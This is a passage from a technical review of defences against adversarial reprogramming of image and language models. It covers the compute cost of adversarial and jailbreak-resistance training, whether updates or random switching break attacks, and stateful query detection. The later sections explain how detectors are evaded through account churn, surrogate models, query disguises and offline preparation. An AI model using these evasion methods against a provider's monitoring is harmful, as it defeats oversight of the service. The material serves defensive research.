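A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the dataset became. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the rest have to come from a generative model, and B and E also depend on the quality of those images. Under this law, the previous record holder appeared too large for its compute budget. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the record by about one percentage point using a network less than a third as large.

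Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.7% accuracy under attack, a record in 2024. Training it took 300 million different synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network only sorts small photographs into ten classes, yet its training took at least a fortieth as many operations as training a language model with 6.7 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes about 4 × 10²². At the ideal processor speed that Bartoldson and colleagues assume elsewhere, 10²¹ operations take about 660 hours on one modern graphics processor. By contrast, Wong and colleagues note that standard networks for the same dataset can train in minutes.

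Matching human accuracy under attack would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 processors. Even then, accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, three members of the research team also misclassified about 10% of the attacked images. That figure assumes they would have correctly classified every image that the network did. Some of the images they misclassified no longer showed the object in the label.

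Generating synthetic data can take more compute than the training itself. Debenedetti and colleagues leave it out of their count because they consider it small next to training, and because other training runs can reuse the images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes adversarial training for CLIP on ImageNet photographs with machine-written captions. Writing the captions took ten days on two A100 processors, or 480 processor-hours. Training the smaller CLIP took about 10 hours on one A100, and training the larger one took six days on four, or 576 processor-hours. For someone who needed only the smaller model, the captions would take about 48 times as much compute as the training.

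Larger networks also need more compute for every query. In Debenedetti and colleagues' study, one forward pass took 10.5 billion operations on the smallest network and 77.6 billion on the largest. A provider who chose the largest for its robustness would therefore use about seven times as much compute per query. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a provider could instead halve the size of the best network for its training budget and get the same robustness with about 10% more training compute.

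### Language models

Hardening a language model can be much cheaper in absolute terms, because researchers usually start from a finished model and give it a short round of extra training. *MixAT* (2025) compares several methods on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights:

- R2D2 trains the model on text strings found by GCG, an automated search for words or symbols that make a model comply with a harmful request.
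- CAT perturbs the lists of numbers that represent the words in the prompt, which takes much less compute than searching for real text.
- MixAT rephrases harmful requests and perturbs many of the rephrased versions as CAT does. A variant adds some GCG strings.

The table shows how much compute each method requires and two of its effects. "Attack success" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks worked. "Harmless requests" is the model's score on 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse.

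| Method | Processor-hours | Estimated cost | Attack success | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 128 (A100) | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 13 (A100) | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 8 (A100) | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 16 (H200) | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The most expensive method did worst on both measures. Adding GCG strings to MixAT multiplied the cost by about seven and halved attack success, which was a difference of three requests out of 40. A MixAT run on Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, cost about $53.

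These bills are small because a MixAT run has only 300 updates and adjusts a small set of added weights. Each update still takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimated the arithmetic needed to harden text classifiers built from language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, one training example of 512 tokens took 185 trillion operations with CAT and 167 trillion with LAT, which perturbs the model's internal activity. By the same counting rule, ordinary training of all the weights would take about 25 trillion. CAT thus takes 7.5 times as many operations as ordinary training and LAT takes 6.8 times as many, close to the ratio of 6.3 that the image formula gives for an eight-step attack.

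Training with R2D2 took 3,750 trillion operations per example, about 150 times as many as ordinary training. The GCG attack still succeeded against the R2D2 model 58% of the time, compared with 2% against the model trained with LAT.

He and colleagues reduced LAT's compute by designing each attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model and training only a tiny set of added weights. This saved 30% of operations on average, but the GCG attack's success rate on the Llama model rose from 2% to 15%. On a model with three billion weights, they measured a 13% reduction in time per update, less than their estimated reduction in operations.

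*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training with four kinds of attack took about 20 hours on one H100 processor for a small search model, 160 processor-hours for a ranking model with 0.6 billion weights, and 36 processor-hours for a grading model with three billion. The number of weights alone predicts compute poorly because the amount of training differs between applications.

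### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, seven-step training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.0% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.8% to 59.9% on CIFAR-100. Two-step training on CIFAR-100 kept accuracy at 67.9%, but the network was less robust, with 17.1% accuracy under attack compared with 22.8% for seven-step training. The lower-compute methods also reduce accuracy, and the free method with m set to 8 reached 62.1% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images.

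Enough compute can recover much of the lost accuracy, at least on easy data. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best standard networks get close to 100%. The gap can be much wider on ImageNet, where the robust ResNet-18 used in the 2025 visual prompting experiments scored 21 points lower than the standard version.

For language models, the loss can be hard to see on ordinary tests. After MixAT training, Qwen2.5-32B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 81.1% to 80.7%, but its score on the harmless requests fell from 98.8% to 47.2%.

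Defensive distillation costs much less accuracy, at most 1.4 points in Papernot and colleagues' tests on small networks.

Because adversarial training can harm ordinary performance, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) recommends against adversarially training every model and suggests it may be most relevant for models with security applications. A provider worried about reprogramming would have to decide whether the risk of stolen computation justifies giving all its customers a worse model.

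### Paying again for every release

A provider who trains every release from scratch needs the full extra compute each time. Four releases would take about as much compute as 31 standard training runs if each used ten-step adversarial training, or about eight if each used distillation.

Adversarial fine-tuning takes less compute than adversarial training from the start. Suppose a provider trains each release in the standard way and then adds a round of ten-step adversarial training that is 1% as long. Each update in that round takes 7.7 times as much compute as a standard update, so the round adds 7.7% to the compute used for the original training. The 1% is made up for the example, and nobody seems to have tested whether such a short round gives any protection against reprogramming.

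A provider can also build several products on one robust model. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) points out that only the original model needs adversarial training, and that fine-tuning it for a new task takes the same compute as fine-tuning a standard model. If the provider replaces the original model, it has to repeat the adversarial training.

Each release also needs testing. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the most demanding test took about 24 hours on an H100 for each grading model, compared with 36 processor-hours for the adversarial training. A provider worried about reprogramming would have to test against a reprogramming attack as well.

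### What the spending buys

Nearly all the image results above are for very small perturbations. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four strong ImageNet classifiers, all trained against perturbations of up to 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and takes others from a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under attacks of the same size. A full-strength adversarial program can change a pixel value by about 128.

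Extra compute helps less when attacks exceed the usual range. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports results for a small CIFAR-10 network and a larger one that trained for almost twice as long. With the paper's method, the larger network's accuracy was 7.2 points higher under attacks of size 8 (58.0% compared with 50.9%), but only 4.5 points higher under attacks of size 16 (26.6% compared with 22.1%).

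The closest thing to evidence on reprogramming comes from Li and colleagues, who learned visual prompts on three robust ImageNet networks. They saw no clear relation between the networks' differences on ImageNet and their differences after prompting. Three networks are weak evidence, but the result gives a provider no reason to expect that a robust model will be harder to reprogram because it took more compute to train.

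Robust networks may resist reprogramming partly because they are weaker classifiers in general. If so, using more compute to recover ordinary accuracy could also make them easier for an attacker to reprogram. Testing this would require training several robust versions of one network with different amounts of compute, then reprogramming each for the same task.

The attacker's compute would have to vary as well. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues that experiments with a fixed amount of compute support only limited conclusions, because more compute for either side could drastically change the attack's success rate. This also applies to the 2025 reprogramming results, because Zhou and colleagues stopped training their patterns after 60 passes through the data.

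A defence designed against reprogramming might not need more compute than ordinary adversarial training. The owner could keep one adversarial program for each forbidden task and update it once per training step, using the same backward pass that updates the weights, as in the free method. For each task, an extra batch of images the same size as the ordinary one would add 3 units to the usual 3, so one forbidden task would double the training compute and five would multiply it by six. This estimate is only a count of passes, and nobody seems to have tried the method. The failures of one-step training suggest that a network might learn to defeat such a weak, predictable attack but remain vulnerable to a program that someone trains properly after release.

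## Does updating or randomising the model break an attacker's program?

An update may well stop an old adversarial program from working, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The attacker can also train a new program for the updated model, sometimes in seconds. Hierarchical random switching, a defence that changes the model at every query, made a small network harder to reprogram in a test by its designers, but it needs far more training compute and storage than an ordinary model.

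### Why an update might help

Let L(P, θ) be the average loss on the new task with program P and weights θ. When the owner changes the weights to θ′, an attacker who keeps using the old program pays a penalty of

L(P_old, θ′) − L(P_new, θ′)

where P_new is the program they would have learned on the updated model. No published experiment seems to have measured this gap by running an old program on a newer version of the same model. The penalty probably depends on the kind of update. A short round of fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, while retraining from a new random start replaces them all.

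### Do learned patterns survive a change of model?

The closest evidence on retraining comes from language models. In *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) studied soft prompts, which are learned lists of numbers that steer a frozen model towards a task. They trained two new copies of Google's T5 model from different random seeds and also used a larger version. They converted prompts from one model to another using a mapping between the two models' representations of words.

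On a two-way sentiment test, the smaller models scored 59.2% with no prompt and 92.3% with a prompt trained for them. Prompts converted from another model averaged 64.7%, about a sixth of the gain from a prompt trained for the smaller models. When the models had to write an answer instead of ranking the permitted answers, converted prompts scored zero. Prompts also converted less reliably the longer they had been trained on the first model, so a heavily optimised adversarial program might be especially likely to break when the model changes.

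Patterns on images gave more mixed results. In *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about images, to train a frame placed around each image. They then used the frame unchanged on five other models. The table shows accuracy without and with the frame on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

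| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (trained on) | 87.4% → 92.4% | 38.8% → 65.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.1% → 82.1% | 29.0% → 37.8% |
| BLIP2 | 82.4% → 78.6% | 33.1% → 52.7% |
| VPGTrans | 84.6% → 85.8% | 31.6% → 43.0% |
| BLIVA | 89.2% → 78.9% | 33.3% → 27.0% |
| VisualGLM | 91.8% → 81.3% | 20.9% → 20.1% |

The frame lowered accuracy on four of the five other models for CIFAR-10, but raised it on three of the five for SVHN. Two versions of one model would probably have more in common than these models do. On the other hand, all six models could already attempt both tasks without a frame. A classifier reprogrammed with an arbitrary label mapping can't do the new task without its program, so its accuracy could fall to chance if the program stopped working.

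An attacker who expects updates can also prepare for them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues designed a training method that limits how much the frame disturbs the model's image features and favours frames that match a description of the task. A frame trained this way on MiniGPT-4 raised SVHN accuracy on all five other models, and on BLIVA accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.3%. Training on two models at once raised the average gain further. An attacker could similarly train one program on several past versions of a target.

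*Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) reports that most learned prompts for visual concepts work only on the model they came from, and that these prompts resemble adversarial perturbations. But adversarial examples can still partly work on a completely retrained model. In the 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, images made on a separately trained copy of a robust network did more than half as much damage as a direct attack. An adversarial program would probably transfer less easily than these images.

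### Learning a new program

An attacker whose program stops working can learn another if the new model is just as easy to reprogram. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed all six standard ImageNet networks they tried, and Neekhara and colleagues reprogrammed every pre-trained image classifier they attacked. The attacker can also reuse the old program as a starting point. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, a program learned on one architecture cut the queries needed to reprogram another by roughly 80 to 90%, with similar accuracy.

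An update can even help the attacker, because providers usually replace a model with a better one, and better models can be easier to reuse. Li and colleagues tested the one-pass method from *You Only Reprogram Once*, which fits a rule to the model's output scores. Their average accuracy over twelve tasks was 68.6% with ResNet-18 and 78.2% with a larger network trained on far more images.

The table compares the compute needed to update the model with the compute needed to relearn the attacker's program. One unit is one pass through the network for one image, as in the estimates for adversarial training. All rows assume networks of the same size, and the 90 passes for retraining are an assumed, typical figure.

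| Who and what | Images processed | Compute units |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: retraining on ImageNet, 90 passes | 108 million | 324 million |
| Provider: fine-tuning on ImageNet, one pass | 1.2 million | 3.6 million |
| Attacker: CIFAR-10 program, 2018 settings | 90 million | 180 million |
| Attacker: MNIST program, 2018 settings | 24 million | 48 million |
| Attacker: CIFAR-10 pattern, 60 passes | 3 million | 6 million |
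| Attacker: CIFAR-10 rule fitted to scores, one pass | 0.05 million | 0.05 million |

With the 2018 settings, relearning the CIFAR-10 program takes more than half the compute of retraining the whole network, and 50 times the compute of a one-pass fine-tune. The provider would have the advantage if such a small update were enough to break the program. Under the one-pass rule, the attacker has the advantage instead, needing about a seventieth of the compute of the fine-tune. A provider who also hardens every release needs several times more compute.

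In a timed comparison on flower photographs with CLIP, Li and colleagues' method took 17 seconds, while six other methods took between 45 minutes and almost two hours. But it needs the model's full list of scores, and it does worse on tasks unlike the model's original one. On SVHN with ResNet-18, it reached 60.6% with full-size images, and 20 passes of pattern training raised this to 84.7%. Updates would therefore make more work for an attacker if the service returned only the top label or the new task were unusual.

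Some attackers can avoid updates. In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang and colleagues send their data through the service once, use the answers to prepare a local model, and then reprogram that model without contacting the service again. The provider's later changes don't affect the local model. The attacker has to run it on their own computers, so they no longer steal computation, but they can still use the model for a task the provider forbids.

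For attackers who do depend on the service, the frequency of updates matters. Suppose a working program is worth V dollars a day to the attacker, relearning it costs R dollars, and the provider updates every T days. If every update breaks the program and relearning takes no time, reprogramming stays profitable as long as

V · T > R

With made-up figures of $20 for V and $1 for R, the provider would have to update more often than every 72 minutes. A provider who updates every few months would deter only attackers with very high relearning costs or very little to gain. Many providers update their models anyway, so even a small deterrent costs them nothing extra.

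### Updates that bring weaknesses back

An update can also undo protection that an earlier version had. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven robust CIFAR-10 networks, treating each replacement of one by another as an update. Even when the new network was more robust overall, an attack that failed on the old network succeeded on the new one for roughly 2% to 6% of test images.

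In one update that Angioni and colleagues studied, the share of images that an attack could get misclassified fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. About 7.2% of images became safe, but 6.3% became vulnerable. The researchers ran a new attack on each network, so their figures don't show whether old adversarial examples kept working.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the new network f on adversarial images x′ with the loss

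γ · L(y, f(x′)) + α · D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β · c(x′) · D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

L is the usual classification loss for the correct label y, and D is half the squared distance between two networks' logits. The second term keeps f close to f_src, the more robust replacement that f started from. The third keeps f close to the old network f_old, but only where f_old was right (c is 1 there and 0 elsewhere). The weights γ, α and β sum to 1. Training with this loss reduced the share of newly vulnerable images by an average of only 0.18 percentage points over ten updates.

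Fine-tuning without adversarial images was much worse. An existing method that preserves the old network's correct answers cut one new network's ordinary error rate from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised its error rate under attack from 40.7% to 84.1%. A provider who hardened a model once and then updated it in the usual way could therefore lose most of the protection.

Customers don't want their correct results to change, so a provider updating a model has a reason to keep the new logits close to the old ones. This may also make an old program more likely to keep working. That is an inference, and it may be wrong for inputs as strange as a digit inside a garish frame, since the methods above match the logits only on ordinary or slightly altered images.

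### Changing the model at every query

If the model changes between queries, the attacker has no time to learn a new program and needs one that works on every version. Hierarchical random switching (HRS), a defence that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the model in this way. It splits a network into consecutive blocks and replaces each block with several parallel channels that have the same structure but different weights. For each input, a switch picks one channel in every block at random. The chosen channels form an active path, a complete network of the original size.

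Wang and colleagues used two blocks, with up to 30 channels in each. Any channel in the lower block can feed any channel in the upper one, so 60 channels give 30 × 30 = 900 paths. Every path has to classify ordinary images well, so they train the channels from the bottom up:

1. Train 30 complete networks separately, from different random starting weights.
2. Keep the lower part of each as a channel of the first block, and freeze its weights.
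3. Train 30 new upper parts, one at a time, while the first block switches at random below them. Each upper part learns to work with all 30 lower channels.

The table shows results for a small CIFAR-10 network. The last column gives the share of ordinary adversarial attacks that failed, averaged over several perturbation budgets.

| Channels per block | Possible paths | Stored copies of the weights | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that failed |
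|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 1 | 1 | 79.17% | 29.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 78.93% | 61.0% |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 78.76% | 66.7% |
| 30 | 900 | 30 | 78.69% | 69.7% |

Accuracy drops by less than half a point, far less than adversarial training usually causes. Splitting the network into more blocks can lower accuracy further. With five channels per block, accuracy was 78.7% for two blocks and 74.9% for three. Each query takes about as much compute as before, because only one path runs.

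Training takes most of the compute. The upper part of this network has only two small layers, so training one mostly requires forward passes through the frozen channels, which take about a third of the compute of a full training run. If every run takes the same number of passes through the data, the total for 30 channels is 30 + 30/3, or about 40 times standard training and several times what adversarial training takes. The figure of 40 is an estimate based on the procedure.

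Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Block Switching*, describe a simpler design that needs less training. The network switches randomly among five parallel lower parts, which share one upper part, and they retrained it for only five passes on CIFAR-10. A strong adversarial attack succeeded 22.2% of the time, compared with 100% on the ordinary network. They suggest also updating the lower parts periodically, but they didn't test the design against reprogramming.

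### The reprogramming test

Wang and colleagues tested HRS against reprogramming, using the same small CIFAR-10 network with MNIST digits as the new task. The usual frame worked poorly even without a defence. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels and MNIST digits are 28 by 28, which leaves only 240 pixels for the frame.

They therefore gave the attacker a more flexible tool, a locally connected layer. It computes each pixel of the altered picture as a weighted sum of a small patch of the digit image, with separate weights for every position. The attacker reached 90.53% accuracy on the undefended network with 2 by 2 pixel patches and 95.07% with 3 by 3 patches. The label mapping paired each digit with one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

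Over 50 passes of training, reprogramming accuracy was much lower on the HRS networks than on the undefended one, and also lower than on networks with other random defences, such as switching off neurons or adding noise. Wang and colleagues plot the accuracy for HRS but give no number in the text, so it's hard to say how useful the reprogrammed classifier still was.

This is better evidence than we have for defensive distillation, because the same attack worked without the defence. But it covers one small network and one easy task, and the attacker's layer does more than add a fixed pattern. A large ImageNet network gives an attacker a much bigger frame and 1,000 output scores, and nobody seems to have tested HRS on one.

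### Attackers who average over the randomness

A standard way to attack a random model is to average the gradient over several random draws. For reprogramming, the attacker would use

g = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇_P ℓ(f_sₖ(x + P), y)

where ℓ is the loss after the label mapping and f_sₖ is the network along the k-th randomly chosen path. Averaging over n independent draws shrinks the random error by a factor of √n, but takes n times the compute.

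Wang and colleagues tried this averaging with n = 10 for ordinary adversarial examples. It raised the attacks' success rate only slightly, and larger values of n brought no significant gain. Even without averaging, attacks with changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale succeeded 51.1% of the time against HRS and every time against the other random defences.

They don't report an averaging attack for reprogramming. But learning a program already involves some averaging, because it takes many steps and the model can use a different path at each one. The low accuracy on HRS may therefore mean that no single program works well on all the paths. Zheng and colleagues found that reprogramming works best when different images require similar changes to the program, and with HRS the different paths would have to require similar changes too. A longer training run, or a measurement of how well the paths'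 gradients align, would help test this explanation.

An attacker could also query the model several times and take the majority answer. Suppose the new task has two classes and the program gives the right answer for an image on 60% of paths. The majority answer from nine queries is then right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a single query. This takes nine times as many queries, although the provider's computers do the extra work.

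Li and colleagues' rule for reading the output scores might cope with the randomness too. To separate classes c and d, it weights the scores by

Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_d)

where μ_c and μ_d are the average scores for the two classes and Σ measures how much the scores vary within a class. Random switching would add to that variation, and the rule would rely less on the scores that switching scrambles most. Nobody seems to have tried this on a randomised model.

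No later study seems to have attacked HRS directly, so the evidence for it comes from its designers. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* notes that they tested it only against white-box reprogramming, which it calls unrealistic. Switching could hinder black-box attackers more, because they estimate gradients from the change in loss between two queries. The two queries would usually take different paths, and dividing by the small step between them magnifies any difference in loss that the paths cause. With that study's step of 0.1, a difference of 0.5 would add an error of 5 to the estimate. The attacker could reduce the error by averaging, but would need many more queries.

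## Can monitoring queries at run time catch reprogramming?

Monitoring can catch an attacker who learns an adversarial program by querying the service. In what seems to be the only published test, the attack took thousands of queries, and a detector would have banned each account after roughly 50 to 75. An attacker who learns the program offline on a downloaded copy of the model avoids this kind of detection, because they send the service only finished inputs. Nobody seems to have tested whether a service could recognise those inputs.

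### Why black-box attackers stand out

Tsai, Chen and Ho introduced BAR, the first method for reprogramming a model through queries alone, in *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (2020). To estimate one gradient, the attacker sends each image once with the current program and once with each of q slightly shifted programs. The total is

queries = updates × images per update × (q + 1)

With q set to 55, each image goes to the service 56 times per update, and the copies are almost identical. In the settings that Zheng and colleagues later used, each shift has a total length of 0.1 spread over 150,528 pixel values, so a typical value changes by about 0.0003 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a thirtieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Few ordinary customers would send dozens of nearly identical copies of an image.

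Tsai and colleagues attacked two commercial services. On Microsoft's Custom Vision, they reprogrammed a traffic-sign classifier to detect autism from maps of brain activity. Accuracy was 48% with 1,860 queries ($3.72), no better than guessing between two classes, and 67.8% with 10,230 queries ($20.46). They also reprogrammed a Clarifai service, which screens pictures for drugs, gore and nudity, to grade diabetic eye disease in five classes. Accuracy there reached 72.8% with 26,400 queries ($31.68).

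Recent comparisons use far more queries. Zhang and colleagues ran BAR on ten datasets and counted 613 million calls with CLIP and 1.7 billion with an ordinary vision transformer. On the transformer, BAR averaged only 20.4% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for a white-box attacker. After $58 of training queries, GPT-4o's accuracy on satellite images was 59.1%, about the same as the 59.4% it scored with no program. So on these models, the reprogramming that is easiest to detect also works poorly.

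### How the detector works

Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed stateful detection to catch people searching for adversarial examples, and described it in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Zheng and colleagues applied the same design to reprogramming in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*. It works in four steps:

1. A small network, the encoder G, turns each query into 256 numbers, with similar images getting similar numbers.
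2. The service stores those numbers in the account's history.
3. Once the history holds 50 queries, the detector measures the average distance from each new query x to its 50 nearest neighbours x₁ to x₅₀:

   d(x) = (1/50) · Σⱼ ‖G(x) − G(xⱼ)‖

4. If d(x) is below a threshold ρ, the service flags the query and bans the account.

Chen and colleagues don't compare the pictures pixel by pixel, because a slight rotation can change the pixel distance a lot, and because storing customers' pictures takes space and puts their privacy at risk.

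Zheng and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of ImageNet photographs. For a pair at distance D, the loss is ½D² if both photographs belong to the same class and ½ · max(0, 1 − D)² if they don't, so training pulls photographs of the same class together and pushes others apart. The encoder's accuracy was only 63% to 64%, but that may matter little for near-copies, because a network that responds smoothly to its input gives them nearly the same output anyway.

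They set ρ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs arriving in random order. A higher ρ catches more attacks but also flags more innocent customers. (The published version of the paper says the opposite at one point, which contradicts its own rule for flagging.)

### What the test found

Zheng and colleagues reprogrammed AlexNet and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, for two medical tasks, grading diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale and sorting skin lesions into seven types. They mapped six ImageNet classes to each new class, and the program was a frame covering about a fifth of the image.

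The attacker either started from scratch or first learned a program on a surrogate model and then refined it with queries to the target. AlexNet was the surrogate for ResNet-50, and ResNet-50 was the surrogate for AlexNet. The table shows the setting with the most queries for each case. Each detection counts as one ban, after which the attacker continues from a new account with an empty history.

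| New task | Target | From scratch | Starting from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | AlexNet | 134,400 queries, 79.3% accuracy, 2,266 bans | 26,400 queries, 80.3% accuracy, 452 bans |
| Eye disease | ResNet-50 | 134,400 queries, 78.2% accuracy, 2,237 bans | 26,400 queries, 82.2% accuracy, 461 bans |
| Skin lesions | AlexNet | 51,480 queries, 79.7% accuracy, 980 bans | 8,580 queries, 81.2% accuracy, 148 bans |
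| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 51,480 queries, 79.1% accuracy, 973 bans | 8,580 queries, 80.4% accuracy, 144 bans |

Across all settings, attacks from scratch took 43,680 to 134,400 queries, reached about 77% to 80% accuracy and led to 779 to 2,266 bans. Attacks that started from a surrogate took 4,680 to 26,400 queries, reached 76% to 82% accuracy and led to 73 to 461 bans.

The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, so it can make at most one detection in every 51 queries. It made 83% to 97% of the possible detections against attacks from scratch and 68% to 89% against attacks that used a surrogate. The missed detections mostly meant that an account lasted a little longer. Dividing queries by bans gives an average account life of 53 to 62 queries for attacks from scratch and 57 to 75 for those with a surrogate.

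The surrogate was trained on the same data as the target. The published version says this favours the attacker, who would usually know less. It doesn't report how well the surrogate's program worked on the target before any refinement. If the program already worked well enough, the attacker could skip the refinement and avoid the bans that came with it.

The query totals may also be too low. Each equals the number of test images multiplied by q + 1 (for example, 2,400 × 56 = 134,400). But the paper describes ten passes through the training images, which by the BAR formula would take about 1.7 million queries for that attack and 5.1 million for the largest one on skin lesions. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the larger totals are right, an attacker would lose many more accounts than the table suggests.

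### Near-copies don't explain every detection

In the smallest attacks from a surrogate, q was 5, so each image accounted for only six queries per update. The history starts empty after every ban, so at most five of a new query's 50 neighbours were near-copies of it, and the other 45 or more came from different images. The detector still made 68% to 85% of the possible detections, so the encoder must have placed different medical images close together.

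One possible reason is that all the inputs carried the same frame, in which case the detector might also catch a finished program in use. Another is that photographs of skin lesions or retinas resemble one another far more than random ImageNet photographs do, in which case the detector might ban a clinic that isn't reprogramming the model. Sending the same medical images through the detector without a program would help separate the two explanations, but Zheng and colleagues don't report that test.

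### What monitoring costs the provider

If each of the 256 numbers takes four bytes, one stored query takes about 1 kilobyte and a million queries take about 1 gigabyte. The pictures themselves would take almost 150 times as much space. Zheng and colleagues assumed unlimited memory, but a real service would eventually have to delete old queries.

Monitoring doesn't require retraining the model, but it adds computation to every query. Judging by its layer sizes, the encoder does about 1.3 billion multiplications for a 224 by 224 pixel picture. ResNet-50 does about 4 billion, so this encoder would add roughly a third to the compute per query. A provider could probably use a smaller encoder or shrink the pictures first. Comparing a query with 10,000 stored ones takes only about 2.6 million more multiplications.

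False alarms are probably a bigger problem. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a million innocent queries produce about 1,000 flags, roughly as many as one full attack on the skin-lesion task. If flags were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of at least one, so banning accounts at the first flag would shut out many of the heaviest users. The rate could be lower for customers with short histories, because fewer stored queries mean fewer close neighbours. Chen and colleagues say a rate below 0.1% may be necessary in practice.

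A provider could wait for several flags before acting, since an attacker's account would collect them quickly, while an ordinary customer's flags would usually be far apart. It could also respond with something milder than a ban. Wang, Li and colleagues report in *RAPID* (2026) that Anthropic checks requests to its Claude Fable 5 model for signs that someone is using the answers to train a copy, and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. They warn that false alarms from these checks can still make the service noticeably worse for legitimate users.

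Bans deter attackers only if new accounts cost money. If accounts are free, bans do little more than slow attackers down. Suppose an account costs $1, a made-up figure, and 1,000 queries cost $1.50, the Google price that Zheng and colleagues cite. The larger AlexNet attack on skin lesions would then cost about $77 in queries and $980 in accounts from scratch, or $13 in queries and $148 in accounts with a surrogate.

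### Later tests of stateful detection

Researchers have continued to test stateful detection since 2022, but apparently only against attacks that look for adversarial examples or disguise malware.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues proved that a provider can't reduce false alarms without also lowering the ceiling on detection. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), they start with a detector that rounds each pixel and flags a query if the result matches an earlier one. For a single pixel, their bound is

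detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here β is the typical size of the attacker's shifts, measured in rounding steps, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β at 0.5, cutting false alarms from 10% to 0.1% lowers the ceiling from 71.4% to 68.3%. Because the shifts in BAR are so small, the ceiling stays close to 100%, and this limit matters less for reprogramming as Zheng and colleagues tested it.

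Lee, Fang and Chang examined false alarms in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026). They compared their own detector with Blacklight, an older one that reduces strips of pixels to short codes and counts how many match earlier queries. The table shows how many of 100 query sequences of each kind each detector flagged, using ImageNet-sized pictures. Lee and colleagues chose the settings for the tuned version of Blacklight to maximise its overall accuracy.

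| Type of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Stills from a fixed camera | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms but made it miss more than half the attacks. The new detector avoids this by finding groups of similar queries and then testing whether the model's scores for them depend on one another over time. They do in an attack, because the attacker uses each answer to choose later queries, but a camera takes pictures without using the model's answers. The detector processed about 30,000 ImageNet-sized pictures in 2.5 minutes without a graphics processor, or about 5 milliseconds each, and needed about 25 megabytes of memory.

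It isn't clear whether the second check would recognise an attacker who is learning an adversarial program. This attacker also uses earlier answers but moves between many different images, so the pattern in the scores might be weaker.

Detectors designed for one field can also perform poorly in another. According to *MalProtect* (2023), attacks on malware classifiers usually succeeded more than 60% of the time against earlier stateful defences, but succeeded at most about 18% of the time against a detector designed for malware.

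The 2022 preprint of the reprogramming study did not include a test against an attacker who knows about the detector. The published version added one, in which the attacker tried a simple disguise for the queries. The lightest disguise cut reprogramming accuracy from 77–79% to 18–23%, while random guessing would get 20% on eye disease and 14% on skin lesions. The detector still made 47% to 80% of the possible detections against that disguise, and 31% to 70% against the next strongest. Only the two strongest disguises hid most or all of the queries, but they left accuracy below 13%, so the program was useless.

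That is encouraging, but it covers only one disguise. In work on adversarial examples, Li, Zhang and colleagues report in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) that attackers who adapted to two older detectors succeeded 78% of the time against one and 88% against the other.

Li and colleagues' own detector cut this to 4%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. It links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network, instead of judging each query by its distance to others. They assume that attackers can switch accounts at almost no cost, so their defence doesn't rely on bans being expensive. That assumption seems more realistic for services that offer free accounts.

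### When the attacker already has the weights

An attacker who learns the program on a downloaded copy of the model never sends the provider thousands of near-identical queries. After learning it, the attacker sends one query for each new image, as any customer would. Chen and colleagues say their approach can't detect attacks prepared offline.

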